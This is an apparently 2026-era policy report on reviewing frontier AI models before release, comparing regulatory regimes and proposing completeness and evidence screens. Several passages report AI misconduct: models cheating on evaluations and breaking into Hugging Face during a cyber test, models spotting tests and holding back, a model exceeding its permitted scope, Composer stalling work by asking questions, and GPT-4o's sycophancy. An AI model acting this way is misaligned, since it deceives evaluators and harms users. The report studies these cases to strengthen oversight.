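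Nine days later, Newsom asked a group of experts to consider going further. One proposal was to require verification of the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers produce under state law, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). Newsom released the group's recommendations on 18 November. They include baseline standards set by the state, independent testing during training, development and deployment, and letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). These are only recommendations, so a developer releasing a model today still only has to publish its report.

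According to Ziosi and colleagues, SB 53 has inspired similar laws elsewhere, including one in Illinois. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on safety frameworks that developers write themselves and on incident reports to the state.

### China's filing before launch

China regulates generative AI mainly when a company offers it to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in 2023. The measures do not apply to a model that a company only develops or uses internally. Article 17 requires a company whose service could shape public opinion or mobilize people to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, this covers most chatbots open to the public.

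The *Provisions on the Management of Algorithmic Recommendations in Internet Information Services* (2022) explicitly require the authorities to check that an algorithm filing is complete. A company files details of its service and algorithm, with a self-assessment, within 10 working days of starting the service. Within 30 working days, the authorities must either register the filing, issue a number and publish it, or, if materials are missing, refuse to register it and give the company their reasons.

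Regulators have added a more demanding procedure that a company must complete before launching a generative AI service. The company sends the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration an application form, a security assessment report, the user agreement, its rules for labeling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Provincial officials examine the file and can test the service before passing the file to the national administration, which makes its own check. Officials at either level can return the file with questions. The 30-day limit for algorithm filings doesn't apply to this procedure.

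The security assessment follows a detailed technical document, TC260-003, which China's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024. It was the basis for the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in effect since November 2025. The company marks each requirement as met, not met or not applicable, and supplies evidence or reasons. The 2024 document also sets minimum sizes and pass rates for the tests:

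| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
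| Questions the model should not refuse | 300 questions, from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |

A service can therefore give 100 unacceptable answers in a sample of 1,000 and still pass. The last row keeps a company from passing by making its model refuse everything.

An official can use these numbers for a simple screen of the evidence. A test with 800 questions is too small, whatever its results. But the company writes much of its own question bank and could reach the required size with easy questions, so officials learn more by asking their own.

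The tests also cover different risks from the evaluations in the invented submission. The document lists 31 risks, including threats to state power, discrimination, breaches of commercial secrecy, violations of personal rights and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. A company could meet every pass rate without testing whether its model can carry out a cyberattack or help a beginner make a biological weapon.

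Some legal scholars argue that this registration has become a license. The regulation on algorithms lets a company file after launch, and the final 2023 measures dropped the draft's requirement to apply for a security assessment before offering the service. China's law on administrative licensing also restricts ministries' power to create licenses through their own rules. Yet a company that launches a chatbot to the public without completing the second procedure may be ordered to suspend it.

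The authorities can partly justify the procedure by pointing to a 2018 regulation on online services that can influence public opinion, which already required companies to submit a security assessment report before launching a new service. But the procedure also makes companies wait until officials are satisfied with the report, so it works like approval regulation. Without a firm deadline or a clear right to insist on a decision, a missing document can delay a launch indefinitely.

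### Checks before and after release

| Regime | Document and due date | Recipient | Check before release | Check after release | If something is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Model Report, by release or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | AI Office | None required; informal contact possible | The Commission can request more information or evaluate the model | No procedure for returning the report; the Commission can demand the missing material |
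| EU AI Act, Article 91 | Answer to an information request, by the date in the request | European Commission | Not a routine step | The AI Office analyzes the answer | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | Transparency report, by release | The public, on the developer's website | None | The attorney general can bring a case | For large developers, a penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
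| China, algorithm filing | Service and algorithm details with a self-assessment, within 10 working days of starting the service | Cyberspace Administration | None required by the 2022 regulation | Completeness check within 30 working days | Authorities refuse registration and give reasons |
| China, generative AI filing | Security assessment and supporting files, before public launch | Provincial office, then national administration | Officials examine the file and can test the service | Inspections, with orders to correct or suspend | Officials return the file, and the launch waits |

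## What should a gateway for frontier AI ask for?

A gateway for frontier models would need a new list of requirements, because none of these regimes both returns incomplete files before release and asks for much evidence about dangerous abilities. Most of the items on that list already exist in plans for licensing models, standards for fair review and a checklist for reporting test results, but combining them takes some inference.

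### Four gates before release

*Certified Safe* sets out a licensing system run by a hypothetical Federal AI Administration. It would cover any model that a developer plans to train with more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold California now uses. The developer would have to pass four gates:

1. Early in the project, the developer reports how much computing power it plans to use. Most projects fall below the threshold and leave the process here.
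2. Before training, the developer applies for permission to train. It describes the model, the schedule and the planned release, predicts what the model will be able to do at several points during training, and sets out its safety measures and the security of its data centers.
3. During training, the regulator writes a list of requirements for release, and the developer plans experiments to meet each one. Both documents and the finished model must be ready before formal testing starts.
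4. After testing, the regulator checks the results, repeats a sample of the experiments and, if satisfied, issues a document that states how the developer may release the model.

The second gate exists partly because thieves can steal a finished model even if no one has approved its release. If the model turns out far more capable than the developer predicted, the regulator can pause training. A gateway that receives only finished models can't prevent theft or misuse during development, so other rules would have to cover those risks.

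The third gate is the most useful for a screen, because the two sides agree on the tests before either knows the results. *Certified Safe* takes this from aviation, where requirements can be very exact. For example, the power supply for an airliner's emergency lights must last at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing. Few requirements for AI could be so precise today. *Certified Safe* accepts that early lists of requirements may have to rely on broad principles, since very specific requirements could miss important risks and still give an illusion of safety.

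### Why models are harder to approve than medicines

Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* (2024) examines how well the approval process for medicines would transfer to frontier AI. They argue that linking required tests to the power to block a product gives companies a reason to test more than they otherwise would and to follow the regulator's methods closely.

This arrangement suits medicines for reasons that mostly don't apply to AI models. A drug is a molecule that stays the same after the company sells it. Other companies can retrain an AI model or put it in a new harness, which makes it hard to say whether it is still the product the regulator approved. Drug regulators also know where to look for most harms. For example, they have established ways to measure liver damage, and trials are often large enough to estimate how likely it is. Nobody has comparable data on catastrophes caused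 by AI, and testers can try only the scenarios they have thought of. Financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis had the same weakness, because they didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

Enforcement is also harder for AI than for drugs. A drug that fails usually goes unused, but someone could steal an unreleased model and use it. A developer in another country could also build a similar model under weaker rules, and the harm might spread across borders.

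Carpenter and Ezell think the greatest obstacles are the difficulty of enforcing the rules on testing and release, and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. They leave open the possibility that approval could work. American drug law began in 1906 with inspections and the power to remove products, and review before sale came only in the 1930s. Regulators could likewise learn what to test AI for by starting with lighter rules, such as registration and incident reports. But Carpenter and Ezell concede that some risks may be so severe that society could not easily recover from the first mistake.

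A gateway fits this gradual approach because a reviewer can run one without the power to block a release. A legislature could use the gateway's records of what developers sent and what was missing to judge which requirements are practical before making any of them binding.

### A deadline, and what happens when it passes

Even a reviewer who knows what to test for can treat developers unfairly. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that it is reasonable in principle for the government to review models before release. A consultant on AI policy, she proposes standards for how it should do so:

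- A developer can tell from published criteria, before a training run ends, whether the review will cover its model.
- The review has a maximum length. If officials haven't reached a decision by then, the developer may release the model.
- The review ends in one of five ways: release, release with conditions, limited release, a delay of fixed length to obtain more evidence, or a restriction under a named law.
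- Officials explain the outcome in writing and tie their reasons to published standards.
- The developer can appeal to a different authority.

The government could publish the triggers without revealing its tests. American export rules have long used key length to define which encryption they cover, while the methods for assessing it stayed classified. De Mooy also wants published criteria for which organizations get early access to a model, and annual statistics on the number, length and outcomes of reviews.

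De Mooy's standards conflict with *Certified Safe* on what should happen when time runs out. Under *Certified Safe*, a developer can't release a covered model until the regulator approves it. Under De Mooy's default, officials can't block a model by doing nothing, but an understaffed reviewer could let through a model that nobody has finished examining. A developer might also try to use up the review time by withholding a test. The FDA's rule would prevent that by starting the time limit only once the submission had passed both screens.

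The better default probably depends on whether the developer can reverse the release. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, though someone may have misused it by then, but it can't recall open weights that people have already downloaded. One compromise, which goes beyond De Mooy's proposal, would allow release by default for models on company servers but require an explicit decision for open weights.

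Developers will object to any delay, since a rival could release a similar model in the meantime. But Carpenter and Ezell point out that the main costs of this kind of regulation come from the experiments before the decision, and developers can start those early if they know what the reviewer will want. *Certified Safe* shortens the wait, though it doesn't remove it, by having developers plan the tests during training, which takes months anyway, and submit each result as soon as it is ready.

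A reviewer could also save time by letting developers run some tests after release, as a condition of approval, but experience with medicines suggests caution. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study by Moore and Furberg of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to conduct follow-up studies. A reviewer that needs a biological test for its decision should get the results before approval.

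### A checklist that already exists

A detailed checklist already exists for one kind of test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. It covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring method. Twenty-three experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies advised on the standard.

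STREAM has 28 items in six groups: the threat, how the test works, how the testers used the model, the results, the comparison and the interpretation. A report should specify, for example, the exact version tested, which safeguards were on, the number of questions, and what score would show that the model lacks a dangerous ability. Each item has a minimum standard for partial credit and a fuller one for full credit. Only information in the report counts, so readers don't have to search elsewhere. A developer can leave out sensitive details if it gives them to an independent body that vouches for them in the report.

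Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the checklist to reports on three models from spring 2025. They chose companies that were already among the most open about such tests. Some STREAM items are alternatives, which left 23 to score. At least one of the three reports at least partly met 16 of these, and none met the other seven. Individual tests did worse:

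| Developer and model | Best-reported test: items at least partly met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | 11 of 20 that applied |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 that applied |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 that applied |

None of the reports included an example question, full details of how testers drew out the model's abilities, or concrete conditions under which the developer would have abandoned its conclusions.

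The companies wrote these reports before STREAM existed, and current reports may be better. Still, a reviewer that had made every item compulsory in 2025 would have had to reject all three. That would have been harsh, because a developer could often fix the gaps in a few sentences. A gateway should therefore require only a core set of items at first and give notice before adding more.

One objection to a gateway with such a checklist is that it would produce paperwork without making anyone safer. McCaslin and colleagues concede that a report can meet their standard even if its tests are highly flawed, because STREAM measures only the quality of reporting. But when a flawed test is reported well, a competent reader can find the flaw. The reviewer can also make dishonest paperwork risky. *Certified Safe* proposes that regulators repeat some of the developer's experiments and suggests that they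 consider not disclosing in advance which ones. Repeating experiments takes expert staff and full access to the model, so a reviewer with neither should expect more of the paperwork to do nothing for safety.

McCaslin and colleagues called their standard "version 1" and planned to update it, but no later version appears to have been published. Version 1 also leaves out much of the evidence that developers rely on. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes three main methods for testing misuse: automated tests, red-teaming (in which experts try to draw out dangerous behavior), and human uplift trials (which compare people who have the model with people who don't). McCaslin and colleagues cover benchmarks in full but offer only preliminary guidance on uplift trials.

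### Stage one: the completeness list

A completeness list for frontier models could have six items. The last column of the table shows which parts come from an existing rule or proposal and which are inferences.

| Required item | What counts as present | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version and configuration | Identifiers for the weights, harness and safeguards, both as tested and as planned for release | Version and safeguards as tested: McCaslin and colleagues. The rest: inference |
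| Intended release | Who will get the model, how, and whether they can download or retrain it | Planned deployment: *Certified Safe*. Download and retraining: inference |
| Evaluations for each risk | A full report for every risk on a published list | Results of relevant tests: EU Code of Practice. One report per risk: inference |
| Safeguards | Descriptions, known limitations, and test results with safeguards on and off | Descriptions and limitations: EU Code. Both sets of results: inference |
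| Outside testing | Every outside report, with the access and time the testers had, or an explanation of why there was none | Reports or explanation: EU Code. Access and time: inference |
| Known incidents | A dated list of serious incidents in testing or use, or a signed statement that the developer knows of none | Inference |

As with the FDA's device checklist, an explanation could replace some items, such as outside testing, but it shouldn't replace a test of a listed risk.

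The list includes a separate report on each risk because results for one risk can't safely be applied to another. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) tested how much a model helped with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The most worrying help concerned radiological threats. In the chemical tests, the model gave no detectable scientific help, but its help in refining the practical side of an existing plan came close to the study's threshold for material help. An average across all four kinds of weapon could have hidden both findings.

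The signed statement about incidents makes it easier to show that the developer misled the reviewer if an unreported incident comes to light later.

### Stage two: four questions about the evidence

The evidence screen needs staff who understand AI testing, and they would ask four questions.

Gateway staff would first ask whether the testers used the version that the developer plans to release. They would compare the identifiers for the weights, harness and safeguards in each test report with those for the release. If the identifiers differed, the developer would have to explain why the old results still apply, as a device company must when it changes its design after the main studies.

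The second question is whether the testers tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, or because the testers gave it poor instructions, too little time or no tools. *Certified Safe* proposes that testers use every method that users would have after release. If users will be able to retrain the model, for example, testers should consider retraining it too. Staff can check which methods the testers used and how many attempts they allowed, but the substantive reviewers will often have to judge whether that was enough.

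Staff would then look for a meaningful comparison, because a score means little alone. In its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind compared the model's chemical and biological scores only with those of earlier Gemini models, which showed that the new model was better but not whether it was dangerous. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one of the six.

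The format of a test can also spoil a comparison. In OpenAI's report on o3, both o3 and the older o1 scored 59% on a virology test in which the model had to pick one correct answer. The test's makers later ran the version they recommend, in which the model has to identify all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The easier format may have hidden the improvement because both models had already reached the highest score it could usefully measure.

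Uplift trials include their own comparison, but good trials are scarce. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticizes existing studies, including some by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, for inadequate samples, missing control conditions and inconsistent methods. A reviewer that accepted only large, well-controlled trials might have to turn away almost every developer. It would do better to require a comparison that fits the developer's claim. For example, a developer that claims its model gives people no more help than a search engine should compare people using the model with people using a search engine.

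Finally, staff would ask whether the developer disclosed failures, including crashed runs, abandoned tests, attempts at cheating, and disagreements among the people who interpreted the results. STREAM recommends reporting notable disagreements, but the other items are inference. Staff could compare how many runs the developer started and how many it reported, then ask about any difference.

One objection to all four questions is that nobody agrees on how much proof is enough, and Carpenter and Ezell's doubts about measuring catastrophic risk support it. A screen can partly avoid this problem by having the developer commit to a threshold before testing. In an example from McCaslin and colleagues, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that its model lacks expert-level laboratory skills, while a higher score would call for further testing. Staff need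 only check that the developer set such a threshold, justified it and recorded it before the test.

If staff and the developer disagree about whether 60% was the right threshold, the submission should pass and the reviewers should decide. A gateway can't give reviewers the agreed standard they lack, but it can keep developers from choosing their own standard after seeing the results.

### A number that answers the wrong question

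METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In June 2026 it published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The estimate depended on how METR scored runs in which the model had cheated, and METR did not consider any of the three robust.

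Any one of these numbers would satisfy a checklist that required only a time horizon. Suppose a rule required extra safeguards above 40 hours. A developer could avoid them by reporting 11.3 hours instead of 71, even though the model would be the same. An evidence screen would require the developer to report all three figures, how it had treated cheating and how many runs were affected. Reviewers would then at least know if the evidence didn't establish what the model can do.

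Cheating can also reveal more about a model's abilities than its test score does. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, discusses OpenAI's preliminary account of the attack on Hugging Face in July. During a cybersecurity test, models used a previously unknown software flaw, moved between systems and obtained information that helped them cheat. A reviewer would learn little from their scores, but the break-in was strong evidence of the ability the test was meant to measure. A developer that deleted those runs as invalid would have removed the most important result.

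A model may also detect a test from clues such as an artificial-looking company network or an exam-style question. If training has rewarded the model for behaving well in such situations, it may refuse a dangerous request in the test and accept a similar one from a real user. It might also perform worse than it could. Either way, the test gives a reassuring result that doesn't predict what will happen after release.

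Developers cite low scores and good behavior to show that a model is safe, and a model's ability to recognize tests weakens this evidence most. If a model completes a difficult hacking task without cheating, it has the ability, whether or not it knew it was being tested. If it fails, it may lack the ability or may have held back.

Staff can ask whether the developer searched its records for signs that the model had recognized a test, how often it found them, and whether the results differed in those runs. They can also ask for tests in more realistic settings. Carpenter and Ezell suggest combining behavioral tests with other methods, such as studying the model's internal workings. None of these methods can yet rule out that a model recognized a test without leaving a sign. A developer that has searched for signs should therefore pass the screen even if it remains uncertain whether the model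 recognized the test, and reviewers should give its low scores less weight.

### One submission from start to finish

The developer in the invented example plans to run its model on its own servers and release it on 12 April 2027. At this gateway, staff have 7 days for the completeness screen and 14 for the evidence screen, and the substantive review must end within 30 days. These limits are also invented.

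| What arrives or begins | Staff deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March: submission without a biological report or version record | 8 March | 5 March: returned as incomplete, with both gaps marked |
| 22 March: the missing documents | 29 March | 24 March: passes the completeness screen |
| 24 March: evidence screen | 7 April | 2 April: returned, because the cyber tests used an older version and the biological report has no comparison with people |
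| 19 April: new cyber tests and a comparison with human experts | 3 May | 26 April: passes the evidence screen |
| 26 April: substantive review, with the clock running from 19 April | 19 May | 17 May: limited release, with written reasons |

In the substantive review, the reviewers find that the model gives beginners real help towards a biological weapon, even with its safeguards on. They allow the developer to offer the model only to vetted customers until the safeguards are improved. The developer can appeal.

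If the developer had sent everything on 1 March, the reviewers would have had to decide by 31 March, in time for the planned release. The gaps moved that deadline back by 49 days. The developer had the file for 34 of those days and staff had it for 15, so the record also shows how much of the delay each caused. Both sides could have avoided some of it. If the developer had shared its test plan in February, staff could have told it then that the biological tests needed a comparison with people.

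Two rules borrowed from the FDA would protect the developer. If staff missed a screening deadline, the submission would move forward automatically, as a 510(k) does. If the developer believed its old cyber tests were still good enough, it could insist on a substantive review, much as a drug company can file over protest.

### Small developers and open weights

A gateway could strengthen the position of large companies. *Certified Safe* concedes that approval could become prohibitively burdensome for small firms or new entrants. Its main answer is the threshold, which would exempt any company that trains with less computing power. But a computing threshold becomes less reliable as methods improve. *Certified Safe* notes that a 2023 model with 7 billion adjustable numbers outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion. De Mooy adds that later training can increase a model's abilities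 without pushing it over the threshold. If regulators lower the threshold to catch such models, they will also cover the small firms it was meant to exempt.

Free templates would make the paperwork easier. McCaslin and colleagues provide a three-page template for test results, and METR (2025) has put a model safety framework into the public domain, with sections on evaluation standards, outside assessors and model reports. Reducing the cost of the tests themselves is harder. A government center could run the most expensive ones for small developers, who would then have to supply the model and its configuration but would not need their own laboratory. *Certified Safe* also raises the possibility of subsidies. Without either kind of government help, the objection would be hard to answer.

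Open-weight developers face the same burdens and some extra ones. Users can remove an open model's safeguards, so the test results without safeguards matter most. Testers should also retrain the model, as a determined user would. Under the compromise on deadlines, the developer would have to wait for an explicit decision. Carpenter and Ezell add that companies and individuals that deploy other people's models often lack the expertise, money and information to test them thoroughly.

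A reasonable rule would make the original developer responsible for the version it publishes, and would not require a submission from everyone who adapts it. The gateway would then apply to the few organizations with the resources to train a frontier model, even if they have small compliance teams. The rule would not cover cases where someone makes a harmless model dangerous after its release. It would also be stricter for open models than for closed ones of equal ability, and might discourage some developers from publishing weights that researchers and small companies could use. The reason for treating open models more strictly is that nobody can take them back after release. That reason is weak for a modest model and much stronger for one that could help a beginner make a biological weapon.

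## What stops being true of a submission when the model changes?

The gateway in the last example is used to assess one version of a model from one submission, and the process is finished when the reviewers decide. This works as long as the product on sale matches the one described in the submission. On 17 May 2027, the reviewers in the example allowed the developer to offer its model to vetted customers. By July, the developer might have retrained the model, rewritten its instructions, connected it to a web browser and doubled its number of customers, all under the same product name. Each change would make some parts of the submission unreliable and leave others usable.

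### What can change after review

Retraining changes the weights, and after that no test result carries over automatically. A developer can also change how a model behaves without changing the weights, by editing the system instructions (the text placed before every conversation to tell the model how to act), adding tools, improving the harness, or letting the model compute for longer before it answers. The developer can also loosen the safeguards or widen access.

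The entries in this table are inferences from how such tests work.

| What changes | What becomes unreliable | What usually still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | All test results, including those of outside testers | The description of the planned release |
| System instructions | Tests of refusals and behavior under the old instructions | Tests run without any instructions |
| Tools | Low scores on dangerous abilities, and any account of what the model can affect | High scores on dangerous abilities |
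| Harness | Low scores on dangerous abilities | High scores on dangerous abilities |
| Computing time per answer | Low scores at the old setting | Results at the old setting, for customers who still use it |
| Safeguards | Attempts by testers to get round the old safeguards | Tests of the model with safeguards off |
| Who has access | The argument that few users could or would misuse the model | Test scores |

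High scores remain valid after more of these changes than low scores do, because a model that fails a task may succeed once someone gives it better tools or more time. The low scores that developers cite as evidence of safety are therefore the easiest to overturn.

A submission can go out of date even when the product stays the same. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its permitted scope. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol before the attack, so a submission made for its release could not have included this test.

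### Successive versions or a model that learns?

A "continuously updated" model could be one whose weights change during use, in response to what users ask and how they react, or one that the developer periodically replaces with a newly trained version. The difference matters to a reviewer because in the second case the developer can submit a fixed version, however soon it is replaced.

Sources from 2026 indicate that deployed frontier models are successive fixed versions. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, published in January, explains that a frontier model's weights are frozen once the developer deploys it, so telling a chatbot it did a good job doesn't change them. Dwarkesh, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, treats learning from deployment as still to come.

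A system's behavior can change even when its weights are frozen. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues distinguish three ways a system can adapt after release. It can use earlier parts of the same conversation, store information to retrieve in later conversations, or change its own parameters, such as its weights. The first two are already in wide use, and researchers are still working on the third.

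Pacchiardi and colleagues write the probability of each possible answer as *p*(· | *z*, *x*), where *x* is the user's request and *z* is the system's internal state, which can include earlier messages, stored memories and the weights. In a frozen system *z* never changes, so a tester and a customer who send the same request have the same chance of getting each answer. Once the system retains anything, *z* depends on what each customer has done before, so those chances can differ between customers.

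Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that current models already show some of the resulting problems within a single long conversation, including weaker refusals. An attacker might also use a series of harmless-looking chemistry lessons to gradually shift a system's behavior. A submission that includes only answers to single questions would miss both. But a reviewer can still test a fixed version of the system in long conversations, or with its memory filled in various ways, and then reset it.

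Harmful material would be much harder to remove if the model's weights changed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* notes that an operator can delete harmful information in a stored document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove harmful patterns from the weights.

One commercial product comes close to learning during use. Cursor, a company that makes software for programmers, has trained its coding model Composer on its users' reactions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the cycle, which takes about five hours, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The company collects billions of tokens (small pieces of text) from users' work with the current version, turns the reactions into a training signal, adjusts the weights, tests the result for serious regressions and releases it. Each version is fixed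 while people use it, but at that pace Cursor could release 216 versions during a 45-day review.

Cursor's tests before each release did not catch every problem. Composer once learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because the training process didn't penalize it for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the training signal. A reviewer with a file on only one version could not have seen the trend.

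### One model in two harnesses

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, which runs the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions.

With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The other harness, Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The two headline scores used different reasoning-effort settings, which control how much computing the model does for each answer. But at the highest setting the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%, so the harness accounts for nearly all of the difference.

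OpenAI had found the same effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again every time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. When OpenAI changed both settings to match its own products, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize has since run its own tests and now publishes both kinds of result. It keeps the Standard harness because a shared, minimal interface makes comparisons between different companies' models fairer.

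For a reviewer of dangerous abilities, what a customer could get the model to do matters more than a fair comparison. Suppose scores on a hacking test depended on the two settings as ARC-AGI-3 scores do, and the developer submitted the lower score with an accurate description of the harness. The submission could pass both screens. If the developer later switched on the two settings for its customers, the weights and product name would still match the file, but the score would badly understate the model's ability. ARC-AGI-3 consists of puzzle games, so the effect on a real hacking test could be smaller or larger.

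The reviewer couldn't correct the old score with a simple formula either, because the changes interact. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. With Provider Adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting, so the effort level made little difference. More effort didn't always raise the score, since Astra scored 35.2% in the Standard harness with effort set to "none", higher than at "low".

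A model's results also depend on its tools. In a separate setup, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own code, and it built small programs for individual games, including a maze solver. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools. Customers can build harnesses and tools that the developer has never seen, so no submission can cover every combination. Testing with the strongest harness available would keep the result valid for longer, though someone might still build a better one.

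### One set of weights in two products

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the two share "identical model weights" and differ in their safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos is for vetted people and organizations. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic had done the same in June with Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

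The safeguards make a large difference to what users can do. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1, with safeguards off, on known flaws in an older version of Firefox running without some of its usual defenses. The model wrote working code to exploit a flaw in 245 of 250 attempts. In Fable 5.1, a detector scans the model's internal activity for signs of cyber work and passes suspicious conversations to a separate model, which helps decide whether to block them. If a conversation is blocked, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead on most interfaces. These safeguards activated consistently across the cyber tests, so Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 gives no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8.

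That conclusion depends on the safeguards working, which needs separate evidence. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to help with exploits and found no method that worked across tasks. Its testers got an exploit in four sessions, but only by having a less capable model supply the critical steps. If Anthropic changed the safeguards, it would need to repeat this testing, but the 245 exploits would still be good evidence of what the weights can do.

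Anthropic adjusted Fable 5.1's safeguards to block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5 did at launch. Like Opus 5, Fable 5.1 also lets anyone search source code for vulnerabilities. Such changes can be improvements, since defenders also need to find flaws. But a reviewer who had approved Fable 5 because of what it blocked would need to check whether that finding still holds for Fable 5.1.

A model's safety also depends on its system instructions. When Anthropic sent the model clearly harmful requests, it avoided helping 94.67% of the time for customers connecting directly without system instructions, and 99.53% of the time on Anthropic's own chat website. These rates correspond to about 53 and 5 harmful answers per 1,000 requests. Anthropic grades strictly, and many of the answers it counted as harmful discouraged drug use but included too much practical detail. Even so, a developer who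 deletes a page of system instructions could lose most of this protection.

Anthropic got the website result using a "near-final" version of the instructions, which is the kind of small flaw an evidence screen is meant to catch. The last edits may have been trivial, but a reviewer would have to see both versions to know.

Access can change while the product stays the same. When it published the system card, Anthropic was offering vetted life scientists looser safeguards and planned to do the same for cybersecurity specialists "in the near future". OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which finds and exploits security flaws, to a small group of customers on 5 November 2026. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI planned to extend access over the following weeks to all approved customers of its program for advanced security work. Test scores stay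 valid in such cases, but a safety argument based on close supervision of a few users becomes weaker with each new group.

### An update that passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in the chatbot ChatGPT, and made it excessively agreeable. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

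OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment of what went wrong. The company had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, they seem to have weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping the model from agreeing too readily.

OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But the company's release process had no test for excessive agreeableness. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and this problem affected ordinary ones. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI overruled them because of the favorable results and later called that decision wrong.

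The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use that the model was behaving badly, and late that night the company changed the system instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A submission for the earlier GPT-4o would no longer have described the product that weekend, though the product name was the same. Rerunning the old tests would not have helped much, because the update had already passed OpenAI's tests. A reviewer using the six-item list from the previous section would probably have accepted the update, unless someone had already put agreeableness on the list of risks. Reviewing each change separately could also have missed the fault, since it may have come from the changes in combination.

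OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It has since promised to announce even small updates and to treat faults in behavior as grounds for blocking a launch. This account comes from the company itself and concerns a model much weaker than today's, but it is unusually detailed evidence, since developers rarely explain why they released something they then withdrew.

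### Can reviewers keep up?

A reviewer would need 45 days per release if it spent 15 days on screening, as the FDA allows for its device checklist, and 30 days on substantive review, the longest access period in the June order. The table below compares that pace with OpenAI's recent releases. Its last column assumes that OpenAI submitted each model on its release date and that one team reviewed them in turn.

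| Model | Release date | Days since the previous release | Decision after a 45-day review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | – | 25 January |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 56 | 22 March |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March | 28 | 6 May |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April | 49 | 20 June |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 77 | 23 August |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 56 | 18 October |

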